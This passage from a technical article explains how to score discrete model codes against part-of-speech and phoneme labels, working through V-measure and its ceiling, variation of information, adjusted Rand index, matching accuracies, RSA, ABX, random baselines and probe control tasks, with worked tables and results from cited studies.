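Splitting code B instead, so that its 10 nouns get one code and its 25 verbs another, increases both homogeneity and completeness. The mutual information and H(K) both rise by 0.302 bits, because all the information the extra code adds is about the tag.

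| Codes | I(C;K) in bits | H(K) in bits | h | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 0.957 | 1.513 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| C in two pure halves | 0.957 | 1.713 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| B in nouns and verbs | 1.259 | 1.815 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

### V as normalised mutual information

The harmonic mean of h and c is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Since 1/h is H(C)/I(C;K) and 1/c is H(K)/I(C;K),

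V = 2 / (1/h + 1/c) = 2I(C;K) / (H(C) + H(K))

This is mutual information divided by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies. For the original table it gives 2 × 0.9569 / 2.9984 = 0.64, as before. With a weight β, the same steps give (1 + β)I(C;K) / (H(C) + βH(K)), so β multiplies the entropy of the codes in the denominator.

Becker's *Identification and Characterization of Events in Social Media* (2011) gives a similar proof in an appendix but defines V as hc/(h + c), without the factor of 2. The resulting formula, I(C;K)/(H(C) + H(K)), would score a perfect match at only 0.5. Higy and colleagues include the factor and report their scores as normalised mutual information (NMI), which they note equals the V-measure.

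NMI may be a different quantity in another paper, because researchers also divide mutual information by the geometric mean of the two entropies, by the smaller entropy or by the larger one. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) write in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that the arithmetic mean is by far the most common choice. But the documentation for an older version of *sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score* specifies the geometric mean, so the function can return different numbers depending on the version. Dividing by the geometric mean gives the square root of hc. Dividing by the smaller entropy gives the larger of h and c, and dividing by the larger entropy gives the smaller.

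Exchanging the codes and the classes swaps h and c but leaves V unchanged, so it is easy to overlook a mistake in the order of the two lists passed to a scoring program. The mistake would make codes that divide each class finely appear to merge several classes. The base of the logarithm affects the entropies but cancels out of all three scores. Scikit-learn uses natural logarithms, so dividing its mutual information by 0.693 converts it to bits.

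### The ceiling on V

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either the classes or the codes. When the codes have more entropy than the classes, the best possible result is therefore I(C;K) = H(C). This happens when the codes subdivide the classes perfectly, so that every code is pure even if a class has many codes. Homogeneity is then 1, but

V = 2H(C) / (H(C) + H(K))

which is below 1. Jerdee and colleagues give an example with 27 objects in three equal groups, which a second grouping divides into nine groups of three. The finer grouping has twice the entropy of the coarser one, so the formula gives 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67, although every small group is pure.

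With 64 equally common codes (6 bits) and a part-of-speech entropy of 3.5 bits, V can be at most 7/9.5, or about 0.74. A V of 0.60 from this model would be much closer to the best possible score than it looks. The maximum falls further as the codebook grows.

| Equally common codes | H(K) in bits | Highest c | Highest V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
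| 256 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The figure of 3.5 bits is realistic for English. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) reports a tag entropy of 3.61 bits for an English corpus with 16 universal tags, and values from 2.73 bits for Telugu to 3.33 for Czech in ten other languages. With 64 equally common codes, the V-measure ceiling would be 0.75 for English and 0.63 for Telugu. A model could therefore score lower on Telugu even if its codes separated the tags perfectly in both languages.

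The ceiling depends on how often the model uses each code, not on the size of the codebook alone. If the model uses only 20 of the 64 codes, equally often, the ceiling rises to 0.89. If the codes have less entropy than the classes, H(K) rather than H(C) limits the mutual information, and the ceiling is 2H(K)/(H(C) + H(K)). A model that uses four codes equally often against tags with 3.5 bits of entropy can reach at most 0.73, by merging whole classes into each code.

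Real codes may be unable to reach even these values. If each of 64 codes covers about 1.6 percent of the tokens, a rare class such as interjections has to share a code with other words, and h falls slightly below 1.

The ceiling is even lower for models that give each word one fixed code, because the code can carry only the information in the word itself. When Pimentel and colleagues trained classifiers on English word vectors that ignored context, 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag remained, so the words provided about 3.22 of the 3.61 bits. With 64 equally common codes, that would limit V to 2 × 3.22 / 9.61 = 0.67. The true limit may be slightly higher, since a better classifier might leave less uncertainty.

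One way to read a score against its ceiling is to divide V by it. When the codes have more entropy than the classes, this gives

V / ceiling = I(C;K) / H(C) = h

so the corrected score is simply homogeneity. In the 100-token example, splitting the determiners lowers the ceiling from 0.99 to 0.93 and V from 0.64 to 0.60, but the ratio remains 0.64.

The highest V a model can reach changes with the two entropies, which limits the comparisons V can support. Rosenberg and Hirschberg wrote that their measures do not depend on the number of classes or clusters and allow comparison across any clusterings. The formulas do apply to tables of any size and always give a number between 0 and 1, but the maximum within that range can differ between models.

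Jerdee and colleagues object that the denominator of the usual NMI depends on the clustering under test, which can change the ranking of two clusterings. Suppose two models are evaluated against the same tags, which have an entropy of 3.5 bits. The first model's codes have an entropy of 6 bits and provide 2.8 bits of information about the tag, and the second's have an entropy of 4 bits and provide 2.45 bits. The first model's codes are more informative about the tags, with an h of 0.80 against 0.70, but their V is lower, at 0.59 against 0.65.

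Jerdee and colleagues argue that normalising should only rescale mutual information, not reorder the results, and that the denominator should be the entropy of the true classes alone. Dividing ordinary mutual information by this entropy gives homogeneity, but a model can get perfect homogeneity by giving every token its own code. When they tested methods for finding communities in networks, this measure worked even worse than the usual NMI because it did not penalise methods that found far too many groups. They therefore also subtract a correction from the mutual information.

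The right ranking depends on the question. Homogeneity is the better guide to whether the codes contain part-of-speech information. If the claim is that the codes *are* parts of speech, the extra entropy of the first model's codes is evidence against that claim, and completeness and V should reflect it.

### The problem of matching

A simpler way to score codes is to match each class with the code that fits it best and measure how well they agree. The clustering F-measure scores each pair of class and code by the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the code's tokens that belong to the class, and recall, the share of the class's tokens that have the code. It then averages the best score for each class, weighting each class by its size.

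This method ignores everything outside the matched pairs. Rosenberg and Hirschberg, following Marina Meilă, call this the "problem of matching" and illustrate it with drawings of several clusterings. The tables below reproduce the scores of the first two, solutions A and B, each with 15 items in three classes.

| Solution A | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Class 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
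| Class 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

| Solution B | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Class 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Class 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In both solutions, each class has five items, and its best code also has five, three of which belong to the class. Precision and recall are both 3/5, so the F-measure is 0.6 for A and B. The original drawings are labelled 0.5, but the text and the formula give 0.6. Labelling each code with its most common class also gives both solutions the same accuracy, 9 out of 15.

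The codes in solution B are nevertheless more informative. An item with code 1 in solution B cannot belong to class 3, whereas every code in solution A leaves all three classes possible. In both solutions, H(C) and H(K) are log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The uncertainty about the class within each code is 1.371 bits in A and 0.971 in B, so the mutual information is 0.214 bits in A and 0.614 in B. Because H(C) and H(K) are equal, h, c and V all equal 0.14 in A and 0.39 in B.

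Matching can also leave out entire clusters. In another pair of solutions, C and D, the F-measure is 0.5 for both because it excludes several small clusters. Those clusters mix classes in C but not in D, and V is 0.30 for C and 0.41 for D. This difference is weaker evidence for V than the comparison of A and B, because the scores are consistent with each small cluster in D containing only one item, and one-item clusters are always pure.

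V avoids the problem because every cell of the table contributes to the entropies, so a code can get partial credit for narrowing down the possible tags. For example, a code that contains only nouns and proper nouns provides information about grammar, even though its most common tag may be wrong for nearly half its tokens.

### What to report beside V

Very different models can have the same V. Suppose again that the entropy of the tags is 3.5 bits.

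| | H(K) in bits | I(C;K) in bits | h | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | 2.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Model 1's codes are fairly pure but split the tags into many parts. Model 2 has fewer, broader codes that often mix tags. Model 1 is better for predicting the tag from the code. Merging some codes might raise model 1's completeness, but no merging could separate the tags that model 2 has mixed. Reporting both h and c shows this difference, which is why Rosenberg and Hirschberg recommend examining the two separately.

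H(C) and H(K) should accompany them because they determine the ceiling. They also let readers convert the scores back into bits, since I(C;K) is h × H(C), and compare results that use different tagsets or frequency bands. If a study omits the entropies, h and c still reveal their ratio, because h × H(C) and c × H(K) are the same quantity:

H(K) / H(C) = h / c

The verb clustering by Vlachos and colleagues shows why the number of clusters is a poor substitute for their entropy. Their 17 classes contain 12 verbs each, so H(C) is log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. The average h and c give an H(K) of about 4.41 bits, which makes the maximum possible V about 0.96. If the roughly 38 clusters had been equal in size, H(K) would have been about 5.24 bits and the maximum V would have been 0.88. The V of 0.58 was therefore further from the maximum than we would estimate from the number of clusters.

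## Other measures and when they disagree

Homogeneity, completeness and V are computed from ratios of entropies. Researchers also score codes by matching them to tags, counting pairs of tokens, training a classifier and comparing distances between whole sequences. These measures penalise different errors, so they often rank the same models differently. Much of the disagreement is over models with many more codes than tags.

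In the earlier table of 100 tokens, code A held 40 nouns and 5 verbs, code B held 10 nouns and 25 verbs, and code C held all 20 determiners.

### Matching codes to tags

Many-to-one accuracy, also called purity, is the share of tokens tagged correctly when each token is given the most common tag for its code. For the 100 tokens it is 85 percent. It shows how often someone who knew only the code could guess the tag. According to *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction* (Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman, 2010), it is the most common measure in research on finding parts of speech without labels.

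Splitting a code can never lower many-to-one accuracy. Splitting the determiners between two codes leaves it at 85 percent, splitting code B into its nouns and its verbs raises it to 95, and giving every token its own code raises it to 100. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues tested Brown clustering, a 1992 method that puts each word type in one cluster, on Wall Street Journal text. Many-to-one accuracy rose to almost 85 percent as they increased the number of clusters to 200.

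The mapping also depends on labelled data, which a user of the codes may not have. In *A Grounded Unsupervised Universal Part-of-Speech Tagger for Low-Resource Languages*, Cardenas, Lin and colleagues (2019) divided English words into 500 Brown clusters, which had a many-to-one accuracy of 81.4 percent. They then mapped the clusters to tags without English labels, by treating the cluster sequence as a cipher and using tag sequences from other languages to break it. Accuracy fell to 56.4 percent.

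Gao and Johnson (2008), in *A comparison of Bayesian estimators for unsupervised Hidden Markov Model POS taggers*, introduced a cross-validated form, which learns the mapping from codes to categories on one half of the corpus and measures accuracy on the other. If every token has its own code, no code in the second half has appeared in the first, so the score is 0 instead of 100 percent. This fixes only the extreme case. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues found that with 1 to 200 clusters, the cross-validated and ordinary scores were so close that one curve hid the other.

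One-to-one accuracy allows each tag only one code and counts the tokens of all leftover codes as wrong. It shows how well the codes could replace the tags one for one. Splitting the determiners lowers this accuracy from 85 to 75 percent. Splitting code B leaves it at 85 percent, although the split makes the codes more informative. Extra codes can lower the score severely. If a model uses 64 codes equally often and there are 17 tags, at most 17/64 of the tokens, or 27 percent, can be correct.

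The result can also depend on how the program pairs codes with tags. A greedy program pairs the code and tag in the table's largest cell, then repeats this with the remaining codes and tags. Suppose code 1 has 10 nouns and 9 verbs, and code 2 has 9 nouns and no verbs. The greedy program pairs code 1 with nouns, which leaves verbs for code 2, and gets 10 tokens right. The opposite pairing gets 18. The Hungarian algorithm, which Fränti (2026) describes in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, always finds the best pairing.

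Cross-validated accuracy and one-to-one accuracy can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Gao and Johnson compared two ways of training a hidden Markov model with 17 states: expectation maximization, the classical method, and variational Bayes, which can favour states with few words. Expectation maximization was slightly ahead on cross-validated accuracy, at 64.7 percent against 63.7, but well behind on one-to-one accuracy, at 43.1 percent against 51.4. Its states predicted the tag about as well but were further from having one state per tag.

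### Variation of information

Variation of information, VI, adds the uncertainty that remains in each direction:

VI = H(C|K) + H(K|C)

VI is 0 for a perfect match, and lower is better. For the 100 tokens, it is 0.53 + 0.56 = 1.08 bits. Splitting a code changes only the contribution of that code's tokens to VI. For instance, splitting the determiners raises VI by exactly 0.2 bits, whatever the rest of the table contains.

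VI has no fixed upper limit and can reach log₂ N bits for N tokens, so a value of 3 bits may be good on one dataset and poor on another. VI also gives overly good scores to codes that distinguish nothing. Gao and Johnson warn that a tagger that gives every word the same tag "does disturbingly well".

In tests by Christodoulopoulos and colleagues on the Wall Street Journal corpus, putting all words in a single cluster gave a VI of 4.33 bits, while randomly assigning them to 45 clusters gave 9.81. One of the 50-state models that Gao and Johnson trained on the same corpus had a VI of 4.48 bits, which is worse than the single cluster's, although its one-to-one accuracy was 41 percent, compared with 14 percent for the single cluster.

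Reichart and Rappoport (2009), in *The NVI Clustering Evaluation Measure*, proposed dividing VI by the entropy of the classes:

NVI = (H(C|K) + H(K|C)) / H(C)

NVI is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when all tokens share one code. It exceeds 1 when VI is worse than it would be for a single code. For the 100 tokens, it is 0.73. Because H(C) is the same for every model tested on the same data, NVI ranks models exactly as VI does and also favours small codebooks. Suppose the tags have 3.5 bits of entropy and a model uses 256 codes equally often, each for only one tag. H(C|K) is then 0 and H(K|C) is 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 bits, so NVI is 1.29, which is worse than the score of 1 for a single, uninformative code.

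### Counting pairs

The Rand index is the share of token pairs on which the codes and the tags agree. They agree on a pair when both put the two tokens in the same group or both put them in different groups. The 100 tokens form 4,950 pairs, and the codes and tags agree on 3,975 of them, so the index is 0.80. With many codes and many tags, most pairs are apart in both groupings regardless of what the model has learned. Fränti notes that the index is therefore close to 1 for almost any reasonable clustering.

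The adjusted Rand index, ARI, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (T − E) / (½(A + B) − E), where E = AB/M

A is the number of pairs that share a tag, B the number that share a code, T the number that share both, and M the number of all pairs. For the 100 tokens, A is 1,850, B is 1,775 and T is 1,325, so E is about 663 and ARI is 0.58. ARI averages 0 when agreement is at chance and is negative when agreement is worse than chance. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) points out that E depends on what random clusterings are assumed to look like. The formula above assumes they have the same group sizes as the real ones.

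The measures respond differently to the two ways of splitting a code.

| Codes | Many-to-one | One-to-one | VI in bits | NVI | ARI | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 85% | 85% | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| C in two pure halves | 85% | 75% | 1.28 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| B in nouns and verbs | 95% | 85% | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

ARI's main weakness for parts of speech is the weight it gives to large classes. The number of token pairs within a class grows with the square of the class's size. In the English Web Treebank, nouns are 46 times as common as interjections, so they form about 2,100 times as many pairs. A model could therefore spread the interjections across its whole codebook with almost no effect on ARI.

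*Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (Gates, 2025) explains how ARI differs from entropy-based measures. Both depend on how far the share of tokens in each cell of the contingency table deviates from the share expected if codes and classes were unrelated. In ARI, the largest cells dominate. Mutual information is approximately half the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by the expected share, so a small class that lines up exactly with a small code counts for much more than it does in ARI.

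Gates built three tables of 100 items, each with classes of 60, 20 and 20 items and codes of the same sizes. In the first, most of the largest class falls in one code and the small classes are scattered. In the third, one class of 20 has its own code, the other class of 20 shares a code with 40 items of the largest class, and the remaining 20 items of the largest class are in the last code. The ARI and V columns below are from Gates, and the accuracies are calculated from his tables.

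| Table | ARI | V | Many-to-one | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.34 | 0.22 | 69% | 69% |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.39 | 76% | 72% |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.60 | 80% | 60% |

ARI is the same for all three tables, while V almost triples. The third table ranks last on one-to-one accuracy but first on V and many-to-one accuracy.

*Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) reports no consensus on whether a measure should be sensitive to group sizes. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends ARI when the reference classes are large and equal in size, and mutual information adjusted for chance when they are unequal and some are small. Parts of speech are unequal in size and some are small, so this rule favors adjusted mutual information for them.

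### Whether V favours many codes

Reichart and Rappoport designed NVI because they thought V gives high scores to clusterings with too many clusters. Their example has 100 items in 10 equal classes. Solution R has 10 clusters, each with 7 items from one class and 3 from other classes. The alternative puts every item in its own cluster. They showed both to 30 university graduates from different fields, who all preferred solution R, but V gives the alternative a higher score.

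| | One cluster per item | Solution R |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.667 | 0.587 |
| NVI (lower is better) | 1 | 0.81 |
| Many-to-one | 100% | 70% |
| One-to-one | 10% | 70% |
| ARI | 0 | 0.41 |

The V and NVI figures are the published ones, though the printed table gives a V of 0.592 for solution R. The difference does not affect the argument.

They found a similar problem in real data. A grammar-learning program had labelled the phrases in 7,422 short Wall Street Journal sentences with 2,916 different labels, of which 2,282 occurred only once. A further step merged these into either 26 labels, the number in the human annotation, or 8, the number of human labels needed to cover 95 percent of the annotated phrases.

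| Labels | V | NVI |
|---|---|---|
| 2,916 | 0.40 | 2.21 |
| 26 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Reichart and Rappoport considered it unreasonable that V was nearly the same for thousands of labels as for eight, because most linguistic theories recognise at most a few dozen phrase types. Their published entropies show that the 2,916 labels removed more of the uncertainty about the phrase type (about 76 percent, against 41 percent for the 8 labels) but had lower completeness (0.28, against about 0.45), which left the V scores nearly equal. NVI separates the three sets clearly, but all its values are above 1, so each set ranks below a single label for all phrases.

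A year later, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about V and recommended it for comparing systems that produce different numbers of clusters. They varied the number of Brown clusters from 1 to 200 on the Wall Street Journal corpus while keeping the 45 Penn tags fixed. Many-to-one accuracy kept rising as the number of clusters grew. One-to-one accuracy and VI were best at about 25 to 30 clusters, well below 45, and then got worse. V was the most stable of these measures. The six other systems they tested showed the same trends.

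They also scored four reference cases.

| Case | V × 100 | Many-to-one | One-to-one | VI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tagger | 95.98 | 97.85% | 97.86% | 0.35 |
| Random, 45 clusters | 0.02 | 13.97% | 2.42% | 9.81 |
| One cluster for everything | 0 | 13.97% | 13.97% | 4.33 |
| One cluster per token | 35.42 | 100% | 0.01% | 15.82 |

One cluster per token gets 0.35 here and 0.667 in the example of 100 items, but both values come from the same formula. When every token has its own cluster, homogeneity is 1 and H(K) is log₂ N, so

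V = 2H(C) / (H(C) + log₂ N)

With 10 equal classes and 100 items, this is 2 × 3.32 / (3.32 + 6.64) = 0.667. The Wall Street Journal tags have an entropy of 4.33 bits and the corpus has about 1.16 million tokens, which gives 2 × 4.33 / (4.33 + 20.15) = 0.35. The same tags with only 1,000 tokens would give 0.61. The undeserved score shrinks as the test set grows, and on the full corpus it is far below the 0.66 and 0.68 of the two best systems Christodoulopoulos and colleagues tested.

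The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, and the dispute is mostly about how to interpret them. V changed little between 8 and 2,916 labels in one study and over most of the range up to 200 clusters in the other. Reichart and Rappoport wanted a measure that penalizes unnecessary labels, so they saw this stability as a fault. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues saw it as an advantage because they wanted to compare systems without the number of clusters determining the result.

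V stays flat when the information that extra codes add about the tag roughly offsets the entropy they add. It falls if the extra codes split tags at random, and it can stay high if each code is so rare that it occurs with only one tag by chance. Jerdee and colleagues observed the second problem in networks whose groups were too faint for any method to find. One method still returned many small groups, and its V was positive, while most of the other measures they tested were negative.

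Christodoulopoulos and colleagues also reported that V was steadier than the weighted version by Vlachos and colleagues, in which β is the number of clusters divided by the number of classes. This result is doubtful. With one cluster per token, β is about 26,000, so the formula they print gives nearly the same value as completeness, 0.21. They report 99.99, which is what the formula gives if homogeneity and completeness are swapped. If the scores for 1 to 200 clusters were affected by the same swap, the experiment tested a weighting towards homogeneity, the opposite of the intended correction.

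With 64 codes and a test set of 100,000 tokens, the clustering is far from one cluster per token, so V is a reasonable summary if it is reported with homogeneity, completeness and H(K). With 1,024 codes and a few thousand tokens, many codes occur only a few times, and Reichart and Rappoport's objection applies.

### Classifiers trained on the codes

A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a small model that learns to predict the label from a network's internal representation. Its accuracy on continuous vectors depends on how powerful the classifier is, but a probe on discrete codes has little to learn. Higy and colleagues show that a logistic classifier can store the share of each class within each code, and that its average loss is then H(C|K). For the 100 tokens, this loss is 0.53 bits.

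When the classifier receives a single code, its best guess is that code's most common class. Its accuracy on new text is therefore essentially cross-validated many-to-one accuracy, and it also tends to rise with the size of the codebook. Training a classifier is useful mainly when it also receives the neighbouring codes, since a table of single codes leaves out information from the surrounding sequence.

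### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares whole utterances. For every pair of utterances, the researcher measures how different their code sequences are and how different their phoneme sequences are, then correlates the two sets of distances. The distance is often edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. RSA requires neither training nor an alignment between codes and phonemes.

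RSA scores are lower when codes carry information that the reference labels lack. Suppose two speakers each say *beg* and *bag*, and the model gives each phoneme one code for the first speaker and a different one for the second. Each code then corresponds to a single phoneme, so homogeneity is 1, and V is 0.79. But the two recordings of *beg* share no codes, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, while *beg* and *bag* from the same speaker differ in only one code out of three. The correlation between code distances and phoneme distances over the six pairs of recordings is −0.5.

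ABX discrimination tests whether a representation keeps minimally different sounds apart. It uses three short recordings, with A and X from the same category and B from another. In the usual version for speech, A and X might both be *beg* while B is *bag*. The error is 0 if X is closer to A than to B, 1 if it is closer to B, and ½ if the distances are equal. The error rate is the average over many triples, and guessing gives 50 percent. *fastabx* (2025), a software library for the test, lets the researcher choose whether X comes from the same speaker as A and B or from a different one. With the speaker-specific codes above, the same-speaker version can have an error rate of 0, while every triple in the different-speaker version is a tie because X shares no codes with A or B.

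ABX comparisons require recordings with enough codes at the right scale. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) notes that the speech model Mimi produces one set of codes every 80 milliseconds, so the codes for a phoneme also reflect its neighbours, and an ABX score cannot separate the phoneme's influence from theirs.

### Four measures on two speech models

Higy and colleagues compared NMI (which equals V), a classifier, RSA and ABX on the same discrete codes, which came from two models. The first, a VQ-VAE, learned to reconstruct sound waves, using about 15 hours of speech from more than 100 speakers. The second learned to match spoken captions to photographs, using 6,000 images and about 34 hours of speech. It processes the captions with four recurrent layers, which pass information along the utterance, and the researchers placed the codebook after the first,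 second or third. They tried six codebook sizes, doubling from 32 to 1,024 codes, trained every version three times from different random starting points, and scored untrained copies as a baseline.

They extracted codes for 5,000 spoken captions, trained the classifier on half of them, and used the other half to score the classifier and compute NMI and RSA. Phoneme labels came from forced alignment. For ABX, they cut 1,000 captions into segments of three phonemes.

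| Measure | Photograph model | Sound-rebuilding model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and NMI | Larger codebooks better; first and second layers best | Little effect of codebook size |
| RSA | Medium codebooks best at the first layer; third layer as good as the second | Larger codebooks worse |
| ABX | Small effect of codebook size, varying by layer | Larger codebooks worse; the largest no better than untrained |

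The classifier and NMI agreed closely, as expected mathematically. RSA probably differed from them because of speaker information. In the photograph model, a separate classifier identified the speaker best from first-layer codes, especially with large codebooks, and hardly at all from third-layer codes. Speaker information does not reduce classifier accuracy and lowers NMI only by adding entropy, but it directly disturbs the distances that RSA compares. This explanation also fits the untrained models. Their codes still contained some phonetic information, which the classifier and NMI detected, but it was mixed with so much other information that their RSA scores were very low.

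ABX differed for another reason, the length of the recordings. When Higy and colleagues computed RSA for the photograph model on the same three-phoneme segments as ABX, the correlation between the two measures across model versions was 0.93, compared with 0.16 when they computed RSA on full captions. The model might have handled short clips badly because it was trained on full sentences, so they also ran it on full captions and cut the segments out of the resulting code sequences. The correlation between ABX and full-caption RSA stayed low, at 0.14, so the short segments themselves were the likely cause.

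Short segments are a problem for large codebooks because a segment of three phonemes contains few codes. With 1,024 codes, two segments often share none, so their distance is 1, the maximum, however similar they sound. Distances therefore cluster at 1. Their skew, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution, was 0.04 for full captions with 32 codes and −7.92 for segments with 1,024. Many ABX comparisons become ties or near-ties, so the error rate moves towards 50 percent even if the codes contain a lot of phonetic information.

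In the sound-rebuilding model, ABX correlated with RSA on both full captions (0.93) and segments (0.92). Higy and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's codes depend on only a short stretch of sound, whereas the photograph model represents the whole utterance. They recommend the classifier or NMI for short segments, particularly when comparing codebooks of different sizes, and advise against relying on ABX alone.

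Trained models generally scored higher than untrained ones, but the match with phonemes was weak by every measure that has a natural scale. The highest NMI was slightly above 0.25, and the highest RSA correlation was about 0.3. The ceiling on V explains little of the low NMI, because even 1,024 equally common codes could reach 0.67 if phonemes have about 5 bits of entropy. With that codebook and phoneme entropy, an NMI of 0.25 would mean that the codes removed about 38 percent of the uncertainty about the phoneme. The percentage would be lower with a smaller codebook.

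### Choosing a measure

Codes can score well on any of these measures and still not be useful for another task. Headden, McClosky and Charniak (2008), in *Evaluating Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging for Grammar Induction*, gave automatically discovered word classes to programs that learn sentence structure without labels. One set of 50 classes had a many-to-one accuracy of 72 percent and led to a parsing score of 31 out of 100, while another set of 50 had an accuracy of 58 percent and led to a parsing score of 57. Human tags led to a parsing score of 72. None of the standard tagging measures, including one-to-one accuracy and VI, correlated well with parsing performance. In speech, *GSLM2* (2026) describes a model whose codes match phonemes less well than its predecessor's but which does better on every other test.

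The choice of measure should follow from the claim that the study wants to support.

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often can we guess the class from the code? | Cross-validated many-to-one accuracy, or a classifier | Usually rises with the number of codes |
| Could each code replace one class? | One-to-one accuracy | Gives leftover codes no credit |
| How much uncertainty remains in both directions? | VI or NVI | Lenient towards very few codes |
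| Do the same tokens belong together? | ARI | Large classes dominate |
| How closely do the two groupings match overall? | V, with homogeneity and completeness | Can reward very rare codes |
| Do similar utterances get similar code sequences? | RSA | Falls if codes carry other information |
| Do the codes keep minimally different sounds apart? | ABX | Unreliable for large codebooks on short segments |

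## How much agreement arises without learning

Codes can agree with part-of-speech tags even if the model behind them has learned nothing about grammar. A V of 0.30 may therefore be evidence of learning in one model but not in another, depending on what codes without the relevant learning would score on the same text. Researchers estimate that score with baselines. Four are useful for discrete codes, and beating each one supports a different claim.

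| Baseline | Where its codes come from | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Token shuffle | The model's codes, shuffled over all tokens | The codes have some connection with the classes |
| Type-level shuffle | One random code for each word type | The codes group different words of the same class |
| Untrained network | The same network with random weights | Training produced the match |
| K-means on input embeddings | Clusters of the vectors that the model stores for its words | The later layers or the codebook improve the match |

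The baselines usually get harder to beat from top to bottom, but an untrained network may score below the type-level shuffle if it gives the same word many different codes.

### Shuffling codes over tokens

A token shuffle keeps the number of tokens with each code and each class but pairs them at random. Some codes will coincide with some classes by luck, and mutual information cannot be negative, so its average is slightly above zero. With R classes, S codes and N tokens, the average is roughly

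E[I] ≈ (R − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

This approximation comes from the chi-squared distribution and becomes poor when many cells of the table would hold fewer than about five tokens. For 45 tags, 45 codes and 1.16 million tokens, it gives an average of 0.0012 bits and a V of 0.0002, which agrees with the random score of 0.02 out of 100 that Christodoulopoulos and colleagues measured. For 17 tags, 64 codes and 10,000 tokens, it gives an average of 0.07 bits and a V of about 0.015, and almost any trained model scores higher than these values.

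### Giving each word one random code

The token shuffle is too weak a baseline because words repeat in text. A model that assigns the same code to every *the* scores higher for grouping determiners, although the code may only identify the word. Suppose a text contains six word types, and someone assigns them codes arbitrarily.

| Word | Tokens | Tag | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | DET (determiner) | 1 |
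| of | 20 | ADP (adposition) | 2 |
| dog | 15 | NOUN | 3 |
| runs | 10 | VERB | 2 |
| in | 10 | ADP (adposition) | 4 |
| cat | 5 | NOUN | 1 |

Code 1 holds 40 determiners and 5 nouns, which leaves 0.503 bits of uncertainty about the tag. Code 2 holds 20 adpositions and 10 verbs, which leaves 0.918 bits. The other two codes are pure, so

H(C|K) = 0.45 × 0.503 + 0.30 × 0.918 = 0.502 bits

I(C;K) = 1.846 − 0.502 = 1.344 bits

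h = 1.344 / 1.846 = 0.73

c = 1.344 / 1.782 = 0.75

V = 0.74

These codes match parts of speech as poorly as they could. The two nouns have different codes, the two adpositions have different codes, and every code shared by two words covers two parts of speech. Shuffling the same codes among the 100 tokens would give a V of about 0.04.

A single draw can score unusually high by chance. Six words can each get one of four codes in 4,096 ways, and homogeneity averages 0.59 over all of them, well below the 0.73 of this draw. A researcher should therefore repeat the shuffle many times, perhaps 1,000, and report the average and the spread.

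The tiny vocabulary exaggerates the effect. With thousands of word types, each code covers many words, so its mix of tags is closer to that of the whole text. But some of the effect remains, because a few words account for many of the tokens. Suppose *the* makes up 5 percent of a text in which determiners make up 9.8 percent, and all other tokens fall evenly into 64 codes regardless of their tags. The code that contains *the* is 78 percent determiners, and this word alone gives the codes 0.14 bits of information about the tag. In a corpus the size of the Wall Street Journal corpus, with 45 tags, a token shuffle would give 0.0017 bits, about one-eightieth as much. Random codes for *of*, *to* and other common words would add more information.

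### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the same problem for probes. A probe that predicts tags accurately may have memorised which tag goes with which word, without using any grammar in the model's vectors. Their control task gives each word type a random tag, which all of that word's tokens share. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that the control had about the same mix of labels as the real task. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) also built its control by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and relabelling the corpus with those tags.

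"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, using the 45 Penn Treebank tags. On vectors from the first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5, because it could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

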